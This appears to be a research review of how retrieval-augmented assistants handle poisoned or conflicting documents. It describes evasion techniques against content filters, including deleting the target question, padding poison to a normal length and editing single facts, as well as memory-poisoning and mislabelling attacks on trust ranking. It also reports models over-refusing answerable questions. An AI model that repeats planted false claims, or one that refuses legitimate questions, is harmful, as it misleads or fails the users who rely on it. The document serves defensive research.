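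*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) describes an assistant for a particle detector at CERN, the European physics laboratory. It would give this job to experts on the detector, who would assign each new document a period of validity. When a new procedure replaces an old one, the old entry is either removed from the collection or marked "obsolete." That seems manageable for a limited set of official procedures, but much less so for years of a company's notes and slides.

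Software can help with old archives. *GVD* (Dalmia and Mukherji, 2026) groups documents into families of versions by comparing the rules they contain. Such a tool could group the refund policies together, but it might well include the altered copy. If the system then assumed the newest file was current, the forgery could become the official version. A member of the policy team should confirm the links between versions.

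Some records will still be incomplete or wrong, and strict filters make such errors more serious. If someone enters the wrong start date for the current policy, the filter removes the only correct document. DeepKnown therefore excludes a document only when the relevant field is very likely to be correct, and otherwise uses the field to adjust the ranking. If too little evidence remains, it relaxes its filters one at a time, and if there is still too little, it gives no conclusion.

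Guessing which of two conflicting facts is current can be worse than leaving the conflict unresolved. Shen and colleagues built a guard that sits between the agent and the store and withholds the older fact. When an early version couldn't tell which was older, it relied on the order of the search results. On a store without status or dates, it kept the revoked policy and withheld the current one, raising the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%. The final version keeps both facts and reports the conflict.

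For refunds, prices and safety rules, a company could reasonably exclude any document whose record is blank. On other topics, it could let the assistant use the document with a note that nobody has recorded whether it is still in force. Until the policy team fills in the record for the 30-day page, the assistant would have to refer refund questions to the team.

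## The view that the model should weigh the documents itself

A company that excludes every document with a blank status record may leave its assistant with nothing to answer from, even when the right page is in the store. It could instead give the model all the documents and let it judge them, as a careful employee would. That employee would notice that the four refund documents disagree, look for dates and authors, doubt an unexplained promise of 180 days and, if still unsure, ask the policy team.

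Strict exclusion also throws away useful material, such as the old terms for a February purchase or a staff note that corrects a typing error. Even the forgery is useful evidence, because a model that reads it next to the official page could warn someone that a false copy is circulating. A filter that drops the file gives no such warning unless someone reads its log.

Some results support this view. *Architecture Matters* tested four ways of reading retrieved text on 921 factual questions, with one poisoned document per question, worded to influence the model's judgement of which source was reliable. The attack succeeded 81.9% of the time against an ordinary assistant and 24.4% of the time against a recursive language model, which uses code to examine the text in pieces and calls itself on them. Without an attack, both answered about 92% of questions correctly, so the more resistant model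 was no less accurate. In *Efficient Prior-Guided Reasoning for Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation under Conflicts*, Yuan, Huang and colleagues had the model write out its prior knowledge before reasoning about the documents, and found that this reduced the harm from conflicting text.

### Noticing a false claim and resisting it

The main objection is that a model can recognise a bad document and still repeat it. Detection is whether the model flags a claim as suspect, and influence is how far the claim changes the answer. The gap between them can be written as

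$$P(\text{answer follows the false claim}\mid\text{model flags the claim}).$$

A model could flag every forgery and still have a value of 1 here, because judging a source and writing an answer are separate tasks. Nothing in an ordinary assistant forces the model to use its judgement of the source when it writes the answer.

*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) tested models with documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, so that no model could know the facts from training. Each document carried a web address as its source. When asked, every model could say which sources were better. The researchers then gave each model one untrustworthy document, such as a piece of fan fiction that mentioned an agency's budget, along with 15 irrelevant ones. They told it to ignore untrustworthy sources and to say "I don't know" if it had nothing reliable. Every model failed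 more than 35% of the time, and most repeated the untrustworthy figure almost every time.

The models did much better when a reliable document gave a different figure. They seem better at choosing between two sources than at rejecting the only one they have. In the refund case, a search that returns only the altered copy is therefore more dangerous than one that returns all four documents.

In *Cordon-MAS*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether instructions could close the gap. They planted poisoned documents for questions from Natural Questions and SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and counted how often the answer endorsed the false claim.

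| Defence | SciFact | Natural Questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 14% | 34% |
| Model told to check for contradictions and ignore suspicious text | 40% | 8% | 24% |
| Model first classifies the documents as safe or dangerous | 14% | 6% | 10% |
| Cordon-MAS | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Yu and colleagues report that the model in the second row noted contradictions in its reasoning and still endorsed the false claim in 24% of cases, and that it answered "I don't know" to 82% of the poisoned questions. The figures total more than 100%, so some replies must have counted as both unless the figures come from different sets of questions. A reply that declines to answer and then repeats the false claim is a milder failure than a confident wrong answer.

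The third row did better partly because the model answered from its own knowledge whenever it judged the documents dangerous.

### The Cordon Principle

Yu and colleagues conclude that no model which writes the final answer should ever read untrusted text. They call this rule the Cordon Principle, and their Cordon-MAS system enforces it by dividing the work among four components:

1. The Extractor reads the retrieved documents and turns them into short claim cards. "Research demonstrates Coltsfoot supports sleep" becomes a card linking Coltsfoot to sleep by the relation "supports", without the persuasive wording.
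2. The Auditor compares the cards and rejects risky claims.
3. The Gate decides whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question, too few, or in conflict.
4. The Synthesizer writes the answer from the approved cards alone.

The Auditor gives each claim $c$ a risk score,

$$R(c)=I(c)\,(1-S(c)),$$

where $S$ is the share of claims about the same thing, from other documents, that agree with $c$, and $I$ is how much the answer changes when $c$ is removed. It rejects claims with a score above 0.65. The idea is that poison tends to have a large effect on the answer and little independent support.

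Across five datasets, Cordon-MAS cut the average attack success rate from 27.5% to 2.1%, but the results vary with the sample. On SciFact, the rate was 2.0% with one set of questions and 26.5% with another.

Isolating the writer doesn't seem to have produced most of the protection. When the researchers removed the Auditor and kept the rest, average attack success rose from 6% to 41%. That is higher than the 27.5% for an undefended assistant in the main test, though the comparison is rough because the runs differ. Attacks can still succeed because a claim card strips out hidden commands and rhetoric, but a card for the altered copy still gives the refund period as 180 days.

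The Auditor depends on agreement between documents. When attackers planted several documents that supported one another, 63.3% of these attacks got through the whole system. Yu and colleagues accept that comparing documents within the store can't solve this, and suggest adding outside evidence such as provenance or signatures.

A fact with one official source causes the opposite problem. Suppose the search returns only the current refund policy. No other document supports the 30-day figure, so $S$ is 0, and removing the policy leaves no answer, so $I$ is probably high. The Auditor would then reject a correct claim because its scores match those of a forgery. If the search returns all four documents, $I$ may be close to 0 for each figure, because the system uses embeddings to measure changes in the answer, and Patil found that embeddings barely change when a number does. All four figures could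 then reach the Gate, which should report a conflict and decline to answer.

Cordon-MAS relies heavily on declining to answer. Without any attack, it answered 60% of questions and got about 49% of all questions right, compared with about 53% for the undefended assistant. So it lost few correct answers and avoided many wrong ones, which weakens the complaint about wasted material. The complaint is stronger for questions that combine facts from several documents. On HotpotQA, a dataset of such questions, Cordon-MAS answered only 40%, because the Extractor reads each document separately and misses the connections between them. The system also cost 2.8 times as much to run.

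### Relaxing the principle for models that reason

Yu and colleagues defend an absolute rule with an informal argument about attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier words to produce the next one. A model can't inspect a suspicious passage without attending to it, and whatever it attends to affects its later calculations. An instruction can weaken that effect but isn't guaranteed to remove it.

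This is true, but a small effect on the calculations need not change the answer. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* also presents evidence suggesting that the fault lies in how models select an action, not in detection or attention. The disagreement matters because an attention problem would affect any model that reads the text, whereas a model might learn to select better actions. If the fault lies in action selection, the principle could be relaxed to let models that reason before answering read untrusted text, while weaker models still could not.

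Ahdritz and Kleiman's results support relaxing it. Reasoning models did better on all the tasks in the study, and OpenAI's o3-mini beat GPT-4o, which is probably a much larger model. Reasoning seemed to help because the model wrote down an assessment of each source and could then use it. But even these models sometimes copied a figure from a source they had just warned against.

Other evidence is less encouraging. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) cites earlier work in which false premises cut models' accuracy by 10% to 72% on questions they could otherwise answer. Telling the models to correct the error worked less than half the time, and training them to reason didn't remove the weakness. People have a similar weakness, since misinformation can keep shaping their conclusions after they accept a correction. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* found that the gap between detecting problems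 and resolving them widens as models get larger, and that prompts urging care made every model more aware of problems but often made its answers less safe.

A model can also go wrong when every statement it reads is true. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes feeds of true posts, selected and ordered to suggest a connection that none of them establishes. In a company, one note might say that the policy team met in April and another that late refunds rose in May. Together, they would suggest that the refund period was extended. Models accepted such conclusions across the versions and reasoning prompts tested. Many unsupported conclusions remained even when several models took a majority vote or another model acted as judge.

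Reasoning seems to justify relaxing the rule when the prompt also contains a reliable document and the model can identify it. The justification is much weaker when the only relevant document is untrusted.

### Misleading posts and the model's own knowledge

The RAGuard benchmark tests models on misleading text that people wrote for their own reasons. In *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) collected 2,648 political claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had judged, about half of them true, and 16,331 related documents from Reddit. Models had to decide whether each claim was true, given either no documents, documents found by a search, or the documents collected for that claim.

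Every system was less accurate with retrieved documents than with none. Accuracy fell further when the models received the documents collected for each claim than when they relied on search. Only 11% of the documents were misleading, 16% were helpful, and the rest were irrelevant.

Part of this result follows from how the researchers built the dataset. They labelled a document by its effect on a language model's verdict, so a "misleading" document is one that had already misled a model. The models also had an advantage, since the claims and PolitiFact's verdicts are public and may well have been in their training data. The benchmark therefore shows that documents can lead a model to the wrong verdict on a claim it would otherwise get right, but not how a model would do on questions its training data didn't cover.

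Yu and colleagues give an example of a model's knowledge winning. A poisoned document said that tracheids, a type of plant cell, belong to the phloem, and an undefended assistant correctly answered "xylem". Textbooks contain that fact, but no textbook contains a particular company's refund period. The difference shows in the rule for updating beliefs on evidence. If $E$ is everything in the prompt, then

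$$\frac{P(30\mid E)}{P(60\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid 30)}{P(E\mid 60)}\times\frac{P(30)}{P(60)}.$$

The last fraction is the model's odds before it reads any documents. For a private fact, those odds reflect only what is usual among shops. They might lead the model to give 180 days a low probability, but they would do the same for a company that really does offer 180 days. To choose between 30 and 60, the model needs the first fraction on the right, and two undated pages from the same team provide almost no evidence for either.

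A model's memory can even do harm. If the company once published its 60-day policy on its website, the model may have learned that figure in training. Asking the model to state what it knows first would then add support for the stale document.

### Declining to answer

A good reader says when the evidence can't settle a question. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models do this by taking questions they could answer and damaging the question or its documents in controlled ways. The 176 methods cover six kinds of flaw, including contradictions, missing facts and false premises, each at three strengths. A model should answer when the flaw is mild, and otherwise refuse and name the right reason. The benchmark has 1,600 items with a single document and 1,506 with several.

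Of more than 30 models, Claude 4 Sonnet did best on single documents, giving the correct refusal 73.0% of the time. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 did best with 47.4%. The scoring is strict, because a model that refuses for the wrong reason gets no credit. If documents about refunds contradict each other, for example, a refusal that blames missing information is marked wrong, even though it still protects the employee who asked.

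Models can also fail by refusing too often. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made on single documents, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. Muhamed and colleagues found that letting Claude 4 Sonnet reason for longer improved its refusals by less than one percentage point. Training helped more. OLMo-2 7B, a small open model, made 3.4 times as many correct refusals after training on preferences between answers as after training on example answers alone.

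These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well score higher. But even a model with a perfect score could not tell the employee the refund period. It should decline to answer because the four figures are undated, and the employee would still have to ask the policy team.

### Giving the model labels to reason with

Defenders of this view can reply that the model lacked the information a person would use. The company could put a line before each passage giving its author, dates and check result. These labels would identify the current policy as the policy team's version, in force since 1 March 2026, and the altered copy as an unapproved file from sales. In the equation above, they supply the evidence that the texts alone do not. The model could then give 30 days as the answer, use the old terms for a February purchase and mention the conflicting file from sales. A fixed rule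 would need a separate provision for each of these responses.

Ahdritz and Kleiman provide some support for this view, since the better models they tested chose well between labelled sources on facts the models couldn't have known. But those sources also differed in style, as with an encyclopedia and fan fiction. The models generally did worse on 413 pairs of real news articles on the same subjects, possibly because both articles in a pair were written in a similar style. If so, the models had been relying partly on style, which would help little with the four refund documents because they are written in nearly the same style.

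Louck, Dvir and Stulman's package test is a harder case for this reply, because naming the publisher of each description stopped none of the attacks. The labels didn't include what the publisher had authority to decide. A label reading "from sales, which does not set refund terms" would give the model that information, though the model might ignore it too. Models might also ignore dates, and researchers have tested this separately.

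The software must also write the labels itself. Otherwise, the colleague could begin the altered copy with "approved by the policy team". Once the company keeps such records, it does not have to leave every decision to the model. Software can remove the rejected draft, which nobody needs for an answer, and the model can weigh the two genuine policies against the date of purchase.

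## Do document filters work on poison written in a different way?

The five views differ first on content filters. People who build filters expect one that catches poisoned documents in a test to catch them in use as well. If they are right, a company could manage without records of authorship and status. People who prefer labels, sources or status records doubt it, because attackers can write poison differently from the test documents.

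### A good ranking with a useless threshold

Most filters give each document a score for how suspicious it looks and block it if the score reaches a fixed threshold. The miss rate is the share of poisoned documents that get through, and the false-positive rate is the share of good documents that the filter blocks. Both depend on the threshold. Researchers often report a third number that doesn't, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned document scores higher than a randomly chosen good one,

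$$\text{AUROC}=P(s_{\text{poisoned}}>s_{\text{good}}),$$

with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

In this invented example, a filter with a threshold of 0.50 scores ten documents, four of which are poisoned. The attacker then rewrites the poison.

| | Four poisoned documents | Six good documents | AUROC | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
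| Test poison | 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90 | 0.30, 0.22, 0.15, 0.10, 0.08, 0.05 | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Rewritten poison | 0.45, 0.41, 0.38, 0.28 | The same | 0.96 | 100% | 0% |

After the rewrite, the filter still scores the poisoned document above the good one in 23 of the 24 pairs, so the AUROC barely changes. However, every poisoned document now scores below the 0.50 threshold, and the filter blocks nothing. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would catch all four poisoned documents but also block one good one. To choose that threshold, the company would have to know that the poisoned documents' scores had dropped, and it has no list of which documents are poisoned.

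### Deleting the question from the poison

In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym looked for this failure in real filters. They used four document collections (general knowledge, medical, financial and legal) and four families of attack: PoisonedRAG, a single false passage framed as a correction, planted instructions, and text meant to make the assistant refuse to answer. They ran ten defences on the same retrieved documents. Seven were their own versions of published methods, and the other three used the same scorer, which they had trained, with different threshold rules.

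They suspected that filters were reacting to an artifact of the test poison, the target question that PoisonedRAG's code puts in front of every planted passage. Of 21 published evaluations, eight verifiably used poison with this feature, and five had a different giveaway, such as repeated text or an unusual length. In one of those five, the good passages all had 100 words and the poisoned ones had 119 to 162, so word count alone gave an AUROC of 0.999. Two evaluations had neither kind of giveaway, and six didn't publish enough to tell.

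The cleanest experiment used the general collection, where the poison was PoisonedRAG's released text. Kumar and Sahaym deleted only the question from the front of each poisoned passage. The search still found 93% of these passages, down from 99%.

| Defence | Miss rate with the question | Miss rate without it | False-positive rate, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity threshold | 100% | 100% | 0.5%, 0.5% |
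| RAGuard | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.5%, 6.1% |
| TrustRAG, grouping stage | 0% | 7.0% | 14.9%, 15.3% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 17.2% | 2.5%, 11.7% |
| Search for the question in the passage | 0% | 88.2% | 2.5%, 2.3% |

RAGuard here refers to Cheng and colleagues' filter. Its AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758, so it became worse at ranking passages as well as at deciding which to filter out. The deleted question had probably contributed to both of the filter's signals, because it made the passage resemble the query and made the passage's first half read differently from its second half.

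The last row is a baseline for comparison rather than a serious defence. It mainly checks whether the question appears in the passage, and on the original poison it beat RAGuard on both error rates. If such a crude check can win an evaluation, that evaluation gives little reason to think a more elaborate filter has learned anything else.

In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in their own defence, which screens documents at import, re-ranks the retrieved ones by trust and has three language models vote on the answer. Against the original PoisonedRAG passages, it cut the attack success rate from 79% to 1%. But every poisoned document had scored exactly 0.500, the threshold, and the whole score came from one check, which looks for the question in the document.

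They then left out the question and gave each document an ordinary title. All 500 documents passed the import check. The attack succeeded 62% of the time with the defence and 56% without it. On a second dataset, the figures were 85% and 86%. The later layers didn't compensate because the planted passages resembled one another and so received higher trust scores than the good passages. When the models disagreed, the system discarded the least trusted document, which was often the good one. In a separate run where all five retrieved passages were poisoned, the three models agreed more than at any other level of poisoning, and 99% of attacks succeeded.

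### Padding the poison to a normal length

In the medical collection, the poisoned passages were much shorter than the good ones. A detector that measured only length made no errors, and four of the eight distinct scoring systems missed none of the poison. Kumar and Sahaym padded the poison to a normal length with shuffled words from good documents, which added ordinary vocabulary but no meaning.

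When the poison was written in a different way, the share missed by TrustRAG's grouping stage rose from 0% to 82.7%. The share missed by the researchers' own scorer rose from 0% to 98.6%, although its AUROC was still 0.953, much as in the ten-document example. The share of planted poison that reached the language model rose from 0% to 94%.

Kumar and Sahaym padded the poisoned passages with shuffled words because real sentences would have mixed the effect of length with the effect of fluency. Fluent padding makes a passage easier to predict, so it hides poison from any filter based on perplexity, whatever the length. RAGuard missed 51.9% of passages padded with real prose and none of those padded with shuffled words. An earlier draft of the study led with the collapse of the perplexity filter under padding, but they withdrew that claim after running the shuffled version. The distinction between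 length and fluency matters less to a company, because an attacker would naturally pad with real prose, which also got 78.1% of the poison past TrustRAG's grouping stage.

The feature that exposed the poisoned documents differed between collections. For the paper's own scorer, deleting the question raised the miss rate by 42 percentage points on financial documents and by about one on medical ones. Matching the length raised it by 98 points on medical documents and by about one on financial ones. A researcher who tried only one of these changes on one collection could easily conclude that the filter was sound.

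Removing both giveaways from the medical poison lowered the scorer's AUROC to 0.503, about the same as guessing. But only 18% of that poison was still retrieved for its question, so most of it could not affect the answer. A better attack edited a genuine passage so that only the target fact changed, then matched its length to the collection. On general-knowledge questions, the search still found 86% of these passages and the scorer missed 94.8% of them, with an AUROC of 0.518. Of all the tests, this one is the most similar to the altered refund policy.

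### Reasons for caution about these results

The tests were small. Each combination used 40 evaluation questions and collections of 21,000 to 34,000 documents, whereas PoisonedRAG's collections had millions. Only the general collection used poison that the attack's inventors wrote. Kumar and Sahaym generated the poison for the other three from templates, which makes the filters look better than they would against more varied text.

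Kumar and Sahaym also re-implemented most of the defences. Their version of RAGuard missed 19.1% of the original poison, while Cheng and colleagues reported 3.8%. Part of the gap may come from the attack, since Cheng and colleagues concentrated on attackers who optimise text against the search software, which tends to make it read oddly. Rebuilding a filter can also introduce mistakes. In an earlier draft, an error by Kumar and Sahaym, since corrected, made another published filter block most good documents.

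One table in the appendix describes its unedited passages as lacking the question, but that description is probably wrong. RAGuard misses only 16.2% of these passages and the search finds 99%, which matches the results for passages that include the question. If the description were right, the table would contradict the study's main result.

For two filters, Kumar and Sahaym avoided the problem by running the released code. Given five good and five poisoned passages, TrustRAG's grouping stage removed 99.6% of the poison when it included the question and 98.0% when it didn't. RAGDefender removed 88.4% and 83.0%. Deleting the question has little effect on these filters because they look for passages that resemble one another. They depend instead on the test poison coming in groups of five passages.

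The researchers report that their own scorer failed worst. An attacker who could repeatedly test documents against it got 97.7% of them through. A different type of model, given the same features, caught all the padded medical poison, so the scorer's failure on that poison was partly specific to it rather than a fault of learned filters in general.

Kumar and Sahaym also propose a quick check on any set of test poison, which measures how often the poison contains the question and how far its lengths overlap with those of good documents. These two measures indicated which of the four collections would be easy, but they pointed the wrong way for 40 of 90 combinations of collection, attack and defence. The check can't predict how a given filter will do. It can flag a benchmark as too easy, though four collections are limited evidence even for that.

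### What defenders of filters can answer

Cheng and colleagues tested RAGuard on poison paraphrased by GPT-4 in one experiment and rewritten by people in another. Across five datasets, it never missed more than 7.7% of the poison. This is the best evidence for the filters, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the question stayed in front of the rewritten text, and Kumar and Sahaym found no released code that would settle it. On Natural Questions, RAGuard missed 1.7% of the passages that people had rewritten and 3.8% of the originals. That would be strange if it were detecting unnatural prose, but a question left in front of the text might explain it.

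The company can also move the threshold, but this works only when the scorer still ranks poison as more suspicious than good documents. For medical poison padded with real prose, Kumar and Sahaym reset their scorer's threshold using the scores of good documents. The miss rate fell from 98.3% to 75.0%, and the false-positive rate rose by 1.47 percentage points. Accepting a false-positive rate of 5% would lower the miss rate to 57.0%. At that rate, an assistant that retrieves ten good passages per question would lose at least one of them on $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, of questions if the errors were independent. Moving the threshold does little for RAGuard, which still missed 79.6% of the poison with the question deleted and the threshold set to block 5% of good documents.

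A company can measure a filter's false-positive rate on its own files, without any poison. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) does something similar for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safety rules. It sets the threshold on real users' prompts and checks it on others. But a company can measure the miss rate only on poison that somebody has already written, so recalibration can keep the false-positive rate steady while the filter misses more and more poison.

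Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) concede in *TRIS* that their filter for copied questions catches almost nothing once an attacker paraphrases. A further layer, in which a language model checks each document against its own knowledge, cut the success rate of these attacks from 32% to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. The layer keeps any document it can't judge, so it would probably let through false claims about private facts such as the refund period.

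The most persuasive reply, to my mind's eye of a company on a budget, is more modest: filters make attackers give something up.

Removing the question from the start of the planted passages cut their number among the top five results from 4.79 to 2.40 in Kumar and Sahaym's test of the released code. In Mohanty and colleagues' undefended system, it cut the attack success rate from 79% to 56% on Natural Questions, but only from 89% to 86% on the second dataset. A filter that forces attackers to drop the question therefore has some value even if it catches nothing afterwards, but a simple text match would force the same change.

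### A test that would settle the matter

Existing studies include parts of a fair test. *ShieldRAG* (2026), another defence, uses poison from several attacks, which helps only if those attacks don't share a telltale feature. Research on detectors of planted instructions goes further. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compares three attacks with five others, but sets the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on the same harmless text it uses for scoring. The study notes that this favours the detectors, since a real system has to fix its threshold in advance. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites work in which ordinary test splits inflated the area under the curve by several points, compared with holding out a whole dataset.

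A decisive test of document filters would run as follows:

1. The filter's builders set the threshold on a company's good files and then change nothing.
2. People who had no part in building the filter write the poison. They include single forgeries, passages without the question, passages of normal length and genuine pages with one fact changed.
3. The testers count only poison that the search still finds and that still makes the false claim.
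4. They report the miss rate for each kind of poison, and the false-positive rate on fresh good files, including old versions, help pages headed with a customer's question and genuine corrections.
5. They repeat the test with an attacker who can submit documents and see which ones get through.

A filter needs to be tested on many independently written poisoned documents. If it misses none of $n$ such documents, its true miss rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence, or 3% for 100 documents. Five versions of the same false claim don't count as five documents here, because they aren't independent.

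The sceptics would be wrong about filters if the miss rate stayed low for every kind of poison, at a false-positive rate the company could accept. Genuine corrections would be the hardest items to classify, and Kumar and Sahaym's tests didn't include them. In the refund case, the policy team's real change from 60 days to 30 and the colleague's false change from 30 to 180 are both edits to a single number. A filter would have to admit the first and block the second using only the text.

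## Can untrusted sources be ranked lower without losing needed evidence?

The five views also differ on whether source trust can be a matter of degree. Under a strict label or status rule, the assistant either may rely on a document or may not. Trust-weighted ranking keeps an untrusted document in the collection but lowers its score, so in theory the assistant uses it only when it finds nothing better. A company could then demote the altered refund copy and still draw on its years of support tickets and meeting notes.

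Whether ranking untrusted sources lower loses needed evidence depends on the size of the penalty. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) measured the penalty's effects on Aegis, an open-source memory system for AI agents. Karunanidhi's company develops Aegis, but the results are unflattering to it, which makes them easier to believe.

### False statements in an agent's memory

The test used 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hidden in long chat histories. Each question had its own memory of about 250 chat rounds, each consisting of a user message and the reply. Aegis retrieved 15 rounds per question, and Claude Sonnet 5 either answered from those alone or reported that they didn't contain the answer. With nothing planted, accuracy was 0.850.

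Karunanidhi then had a model invent a plausible wrong answer to each question and write three short chat rounds that stated it. The rounds read like ordinary conversation and reused the question's key words. For example, for a user with 20 Spotify playlists, they gave the number as 15. The rounds contained no commands, and Karunanidhi didn't refine them against the search. These 360 rounds made up 1.2% of the memory, and accuracy fell to 0.300.

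Aegis screens every item before storing it. In a separate test, its screen caught 83% of planted instructions but rejected none of the 360 false rounds, because nothing in their wording showed that they were false.

Karunanidhi reports the damage as utility retained, the share of a system's normal usefulness that survives while it is under attack:

$$\text{utility retained}=\frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{accuracy without attack}}=\frac{0.300}{0.850}\approx 35\%.$$

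This measure includes losses that the attack success rate misses. An assistant that answers "I don't know" to everything has an attack success rate of zero, but it is almost useless.

### How much similarity beats the trust penalty

Aegis scores each memory $m$ for a question $q$ with a weighted sum,

$$\text{score}(m)=w_s\,\text{sim}(q,m)+w_t\,\tau(m)+\text{other terms},$$

where sim is cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a trust value that depends on the channel the memory came through. It is 0 for untrusted channels, such as web pages and tool output, and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. The other terms cover matters such as age and past usefulness. In the test, the planted rounds had a trust value of 0 and the genuine ones 0.7.

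Suppose an untrusted memory $u$ and a trusted memory $t$ are equal on the other terms. The untrusted one ranks higher when

$$w_s\,\text{sim}(q,u)>w_s\,\text{sim}(q,t)+0.7\,w_t.$$

Dividing by $w_s$ gives the lead in similarity that an attacker needs:

$$\text{sim}(q,u)-\text{sim}(q,t)>\frac{0.7\,w_t}{w_s}.$$

By default, Aegis sets $w_t$ to 0.15 and $w_s$ to 0.60, so the attacker needs a lead of 0.105/0.60, or 0.175. The planted rounds had a lead of 0.32 over the genuine evidence because they repeated the question's wording. Karunanidhi then raised $w_t$ to 0.35 and lowered $w_s$ to 0.45, which raised the required lead to 0.245/0.45, or 0.544, more than the planted rounds had.

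| Set-up | Accuracy | Utility retained | Planted share of retrieved rounds | Questions with a planted round ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing planted | 0.850 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Planted rounds, no trust weight | 0.300 | 35% | 20.0% | 100% |
| Planted rounds, default trust weight | 0.317 | 37% | 20.0% | 87% |
| Planted rounds, larger trust weight | 0.475 | 56% | 8.8% | 2% |

The default weight had no detectable effect on accuracy (p = 0.80). It moved the planted rounds out of first place for some questions, but all three stayed among the 15 rounds that the model read. The larger weight improved accuracy (p = 0.0015), though the memory still lost almost half its utility.

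### When the needed evidence is itself untrusted

In these runs, only the planted rounds had the untrusted label, so it identified every false statement. Karunanidhi removed this advantage with two further collections. One kept the planted rounds and also labelled 18.7% of the memory as untrusted, all harmless chat that the questions didn't depend on. The other had no planted rounds and labelled the genuine rounds that contained the answers as untrusted.

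| Collection | Accuracy without trust weight | Accuracy with larger trust weight |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content mostly harmless, false rounds planted | 0.3167 | 0.7000 |
| Needed evidence untrusted, nothing planted | 0.8583 | 0.0417 |

The defence therefore works when the untrusted content is mostly harmless and nobody needs it. Karunanidhi treats 0.7000 as an upper limit because the weight also removed irrelevant chat that could distract the model. That chat had filled only about one of the 15 places, so removing it seems unlikely to explain the whole increase from the earlier 0.475.

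When the evidence was untrusted, none of the 120 questions had a round containing the answer among its 15 results. The model answered that it lacked the information 96% of the time, which is safer than a confident error but no more useful to the person asking. Ranking untrusted sources lower also creates a new kind of attack, because anyone who can get genuine content labelled as untrusted can keep it out of the results.

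The formula explains why the loss was total. An untrusted round drops out of the results once 15 trusted rounds outscore it. As an invented example, suppose a planted round has a similarity of 0.85 and the genuine evidence has 0.53. With a required lead of 0.544, the planted round drops out only if 15 trusted rounds have a similarity above 0.306. If the genuine evidence is untrusted, it drops out if 15 trusted rounds are above −0.014, as they will be in almost any chat history. The penalty is therefore more likely to remove genuine untrusted documents than forgeries written to match the question. This fits the results, in which the larger weight let through some planted rounds but no untrusted evidence.

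Karunanidhi concludes that no weight in this kind of formula would work, because the lead an attacker can gain is about as large as the natural spread of similarities in the collection. That is plausible, especially since a determined attacker would refine the text and gain a lead of more than 0.32, but Karunanidhi tested only two weights. A trust weight slightly under half the similarity weight would have been just enough to beat these planted rounds, and it might have kept some of the evidence from untrusted sources.

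Karunanidhi expects the loss from ranking untrusted sources lower to grow in proportion to the share of questions that depend on them. Suppose attackers target one question in ten, and the larger weight does no harm when the evidence is trusted. By a rough calculation from the accuracies above, the weight then improves overall accuracy only if fewer than about 2% of questions depend on untrusted evidence, or about 5% with the more favourable 0.7000 result. The limit would be higher for a company that considers a wrong answer worse than no answer.

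### Other ways to combine trust and relevance

A system can multiply a document's similarity score by a trust value instead of adding the two. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) uses trust values based on source type, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed work to 0.30 for AI-generated text. An AI-generated page therefore needs more than three times the similarity score of a peer-reviewed one to outrank it.

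In a test on ten health questions and 120 documents, the share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The share of planted documents fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, and for two questions it rose. The planted documents presumably stayed in the top five because too few of the 15 candidates came from better sources. Ten questions are too few to conclude much more.

*MIRAGE* (2026), a defence for long answers, deliberately limits the effect of trust. It scores a claim mainly by $\log(1+n)$, where $n$ is the number of independent sources that support it. The most trusted website can add at most 0.35 more than the least trusted, while the first supporting source adds 0.69, so agreement is meant to outweigh reputation. However, each further source adds less, and reputation can outweigh the third, which adds only 0.29.

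Like other methods that count agreeing documents, this would work badly after the refund policy changes. If the system counted three old pages with the 60-day figure as independent, they would score $\log 4$, or 1.39. The current policy alone would score 0.69, and even the largest possible advantage in trust would not make up the difference.

Systems that calculate trust from a graph of documents also leave some untrustworthy ones in the results. Li and Chen found that when documents were already re-ranked by trust score, showing the model the scores too raised the share of exactly matching answers from 41% to 46%. They attribute the gain to low-trust documents that remained after re-ranking.

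### Approved articles and the open web

An organisation can also lose needed evidence when it chooses its sources by hand. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) studied Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers the public's questions about the European Union. The university was preparing to relaunch it before a referendum on whether Iceland should resume membership talks.

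The researchers had two versions of the assistant answer the same 287 questions. One drew only on about 670 articles that the service's editors had approved between 2011 and 2013. The other searched the open web, with instructions to prefer reputable sources. Five social science students with a background in EU affairs reviewed 449 of the answers.

Reviewers judged that the assistant answered the question in 48.5% of evaluations when it used the approved articles and 91.5% when it used web search. When it failed to answer from the articles, it usually said so. But 35% of the reviewed web answers cited at least one source that a reviewer considered untrustworthy or irrelevant. Reviewers could flag the approved articles only for being out of date, so the study has no comparable figure for them.

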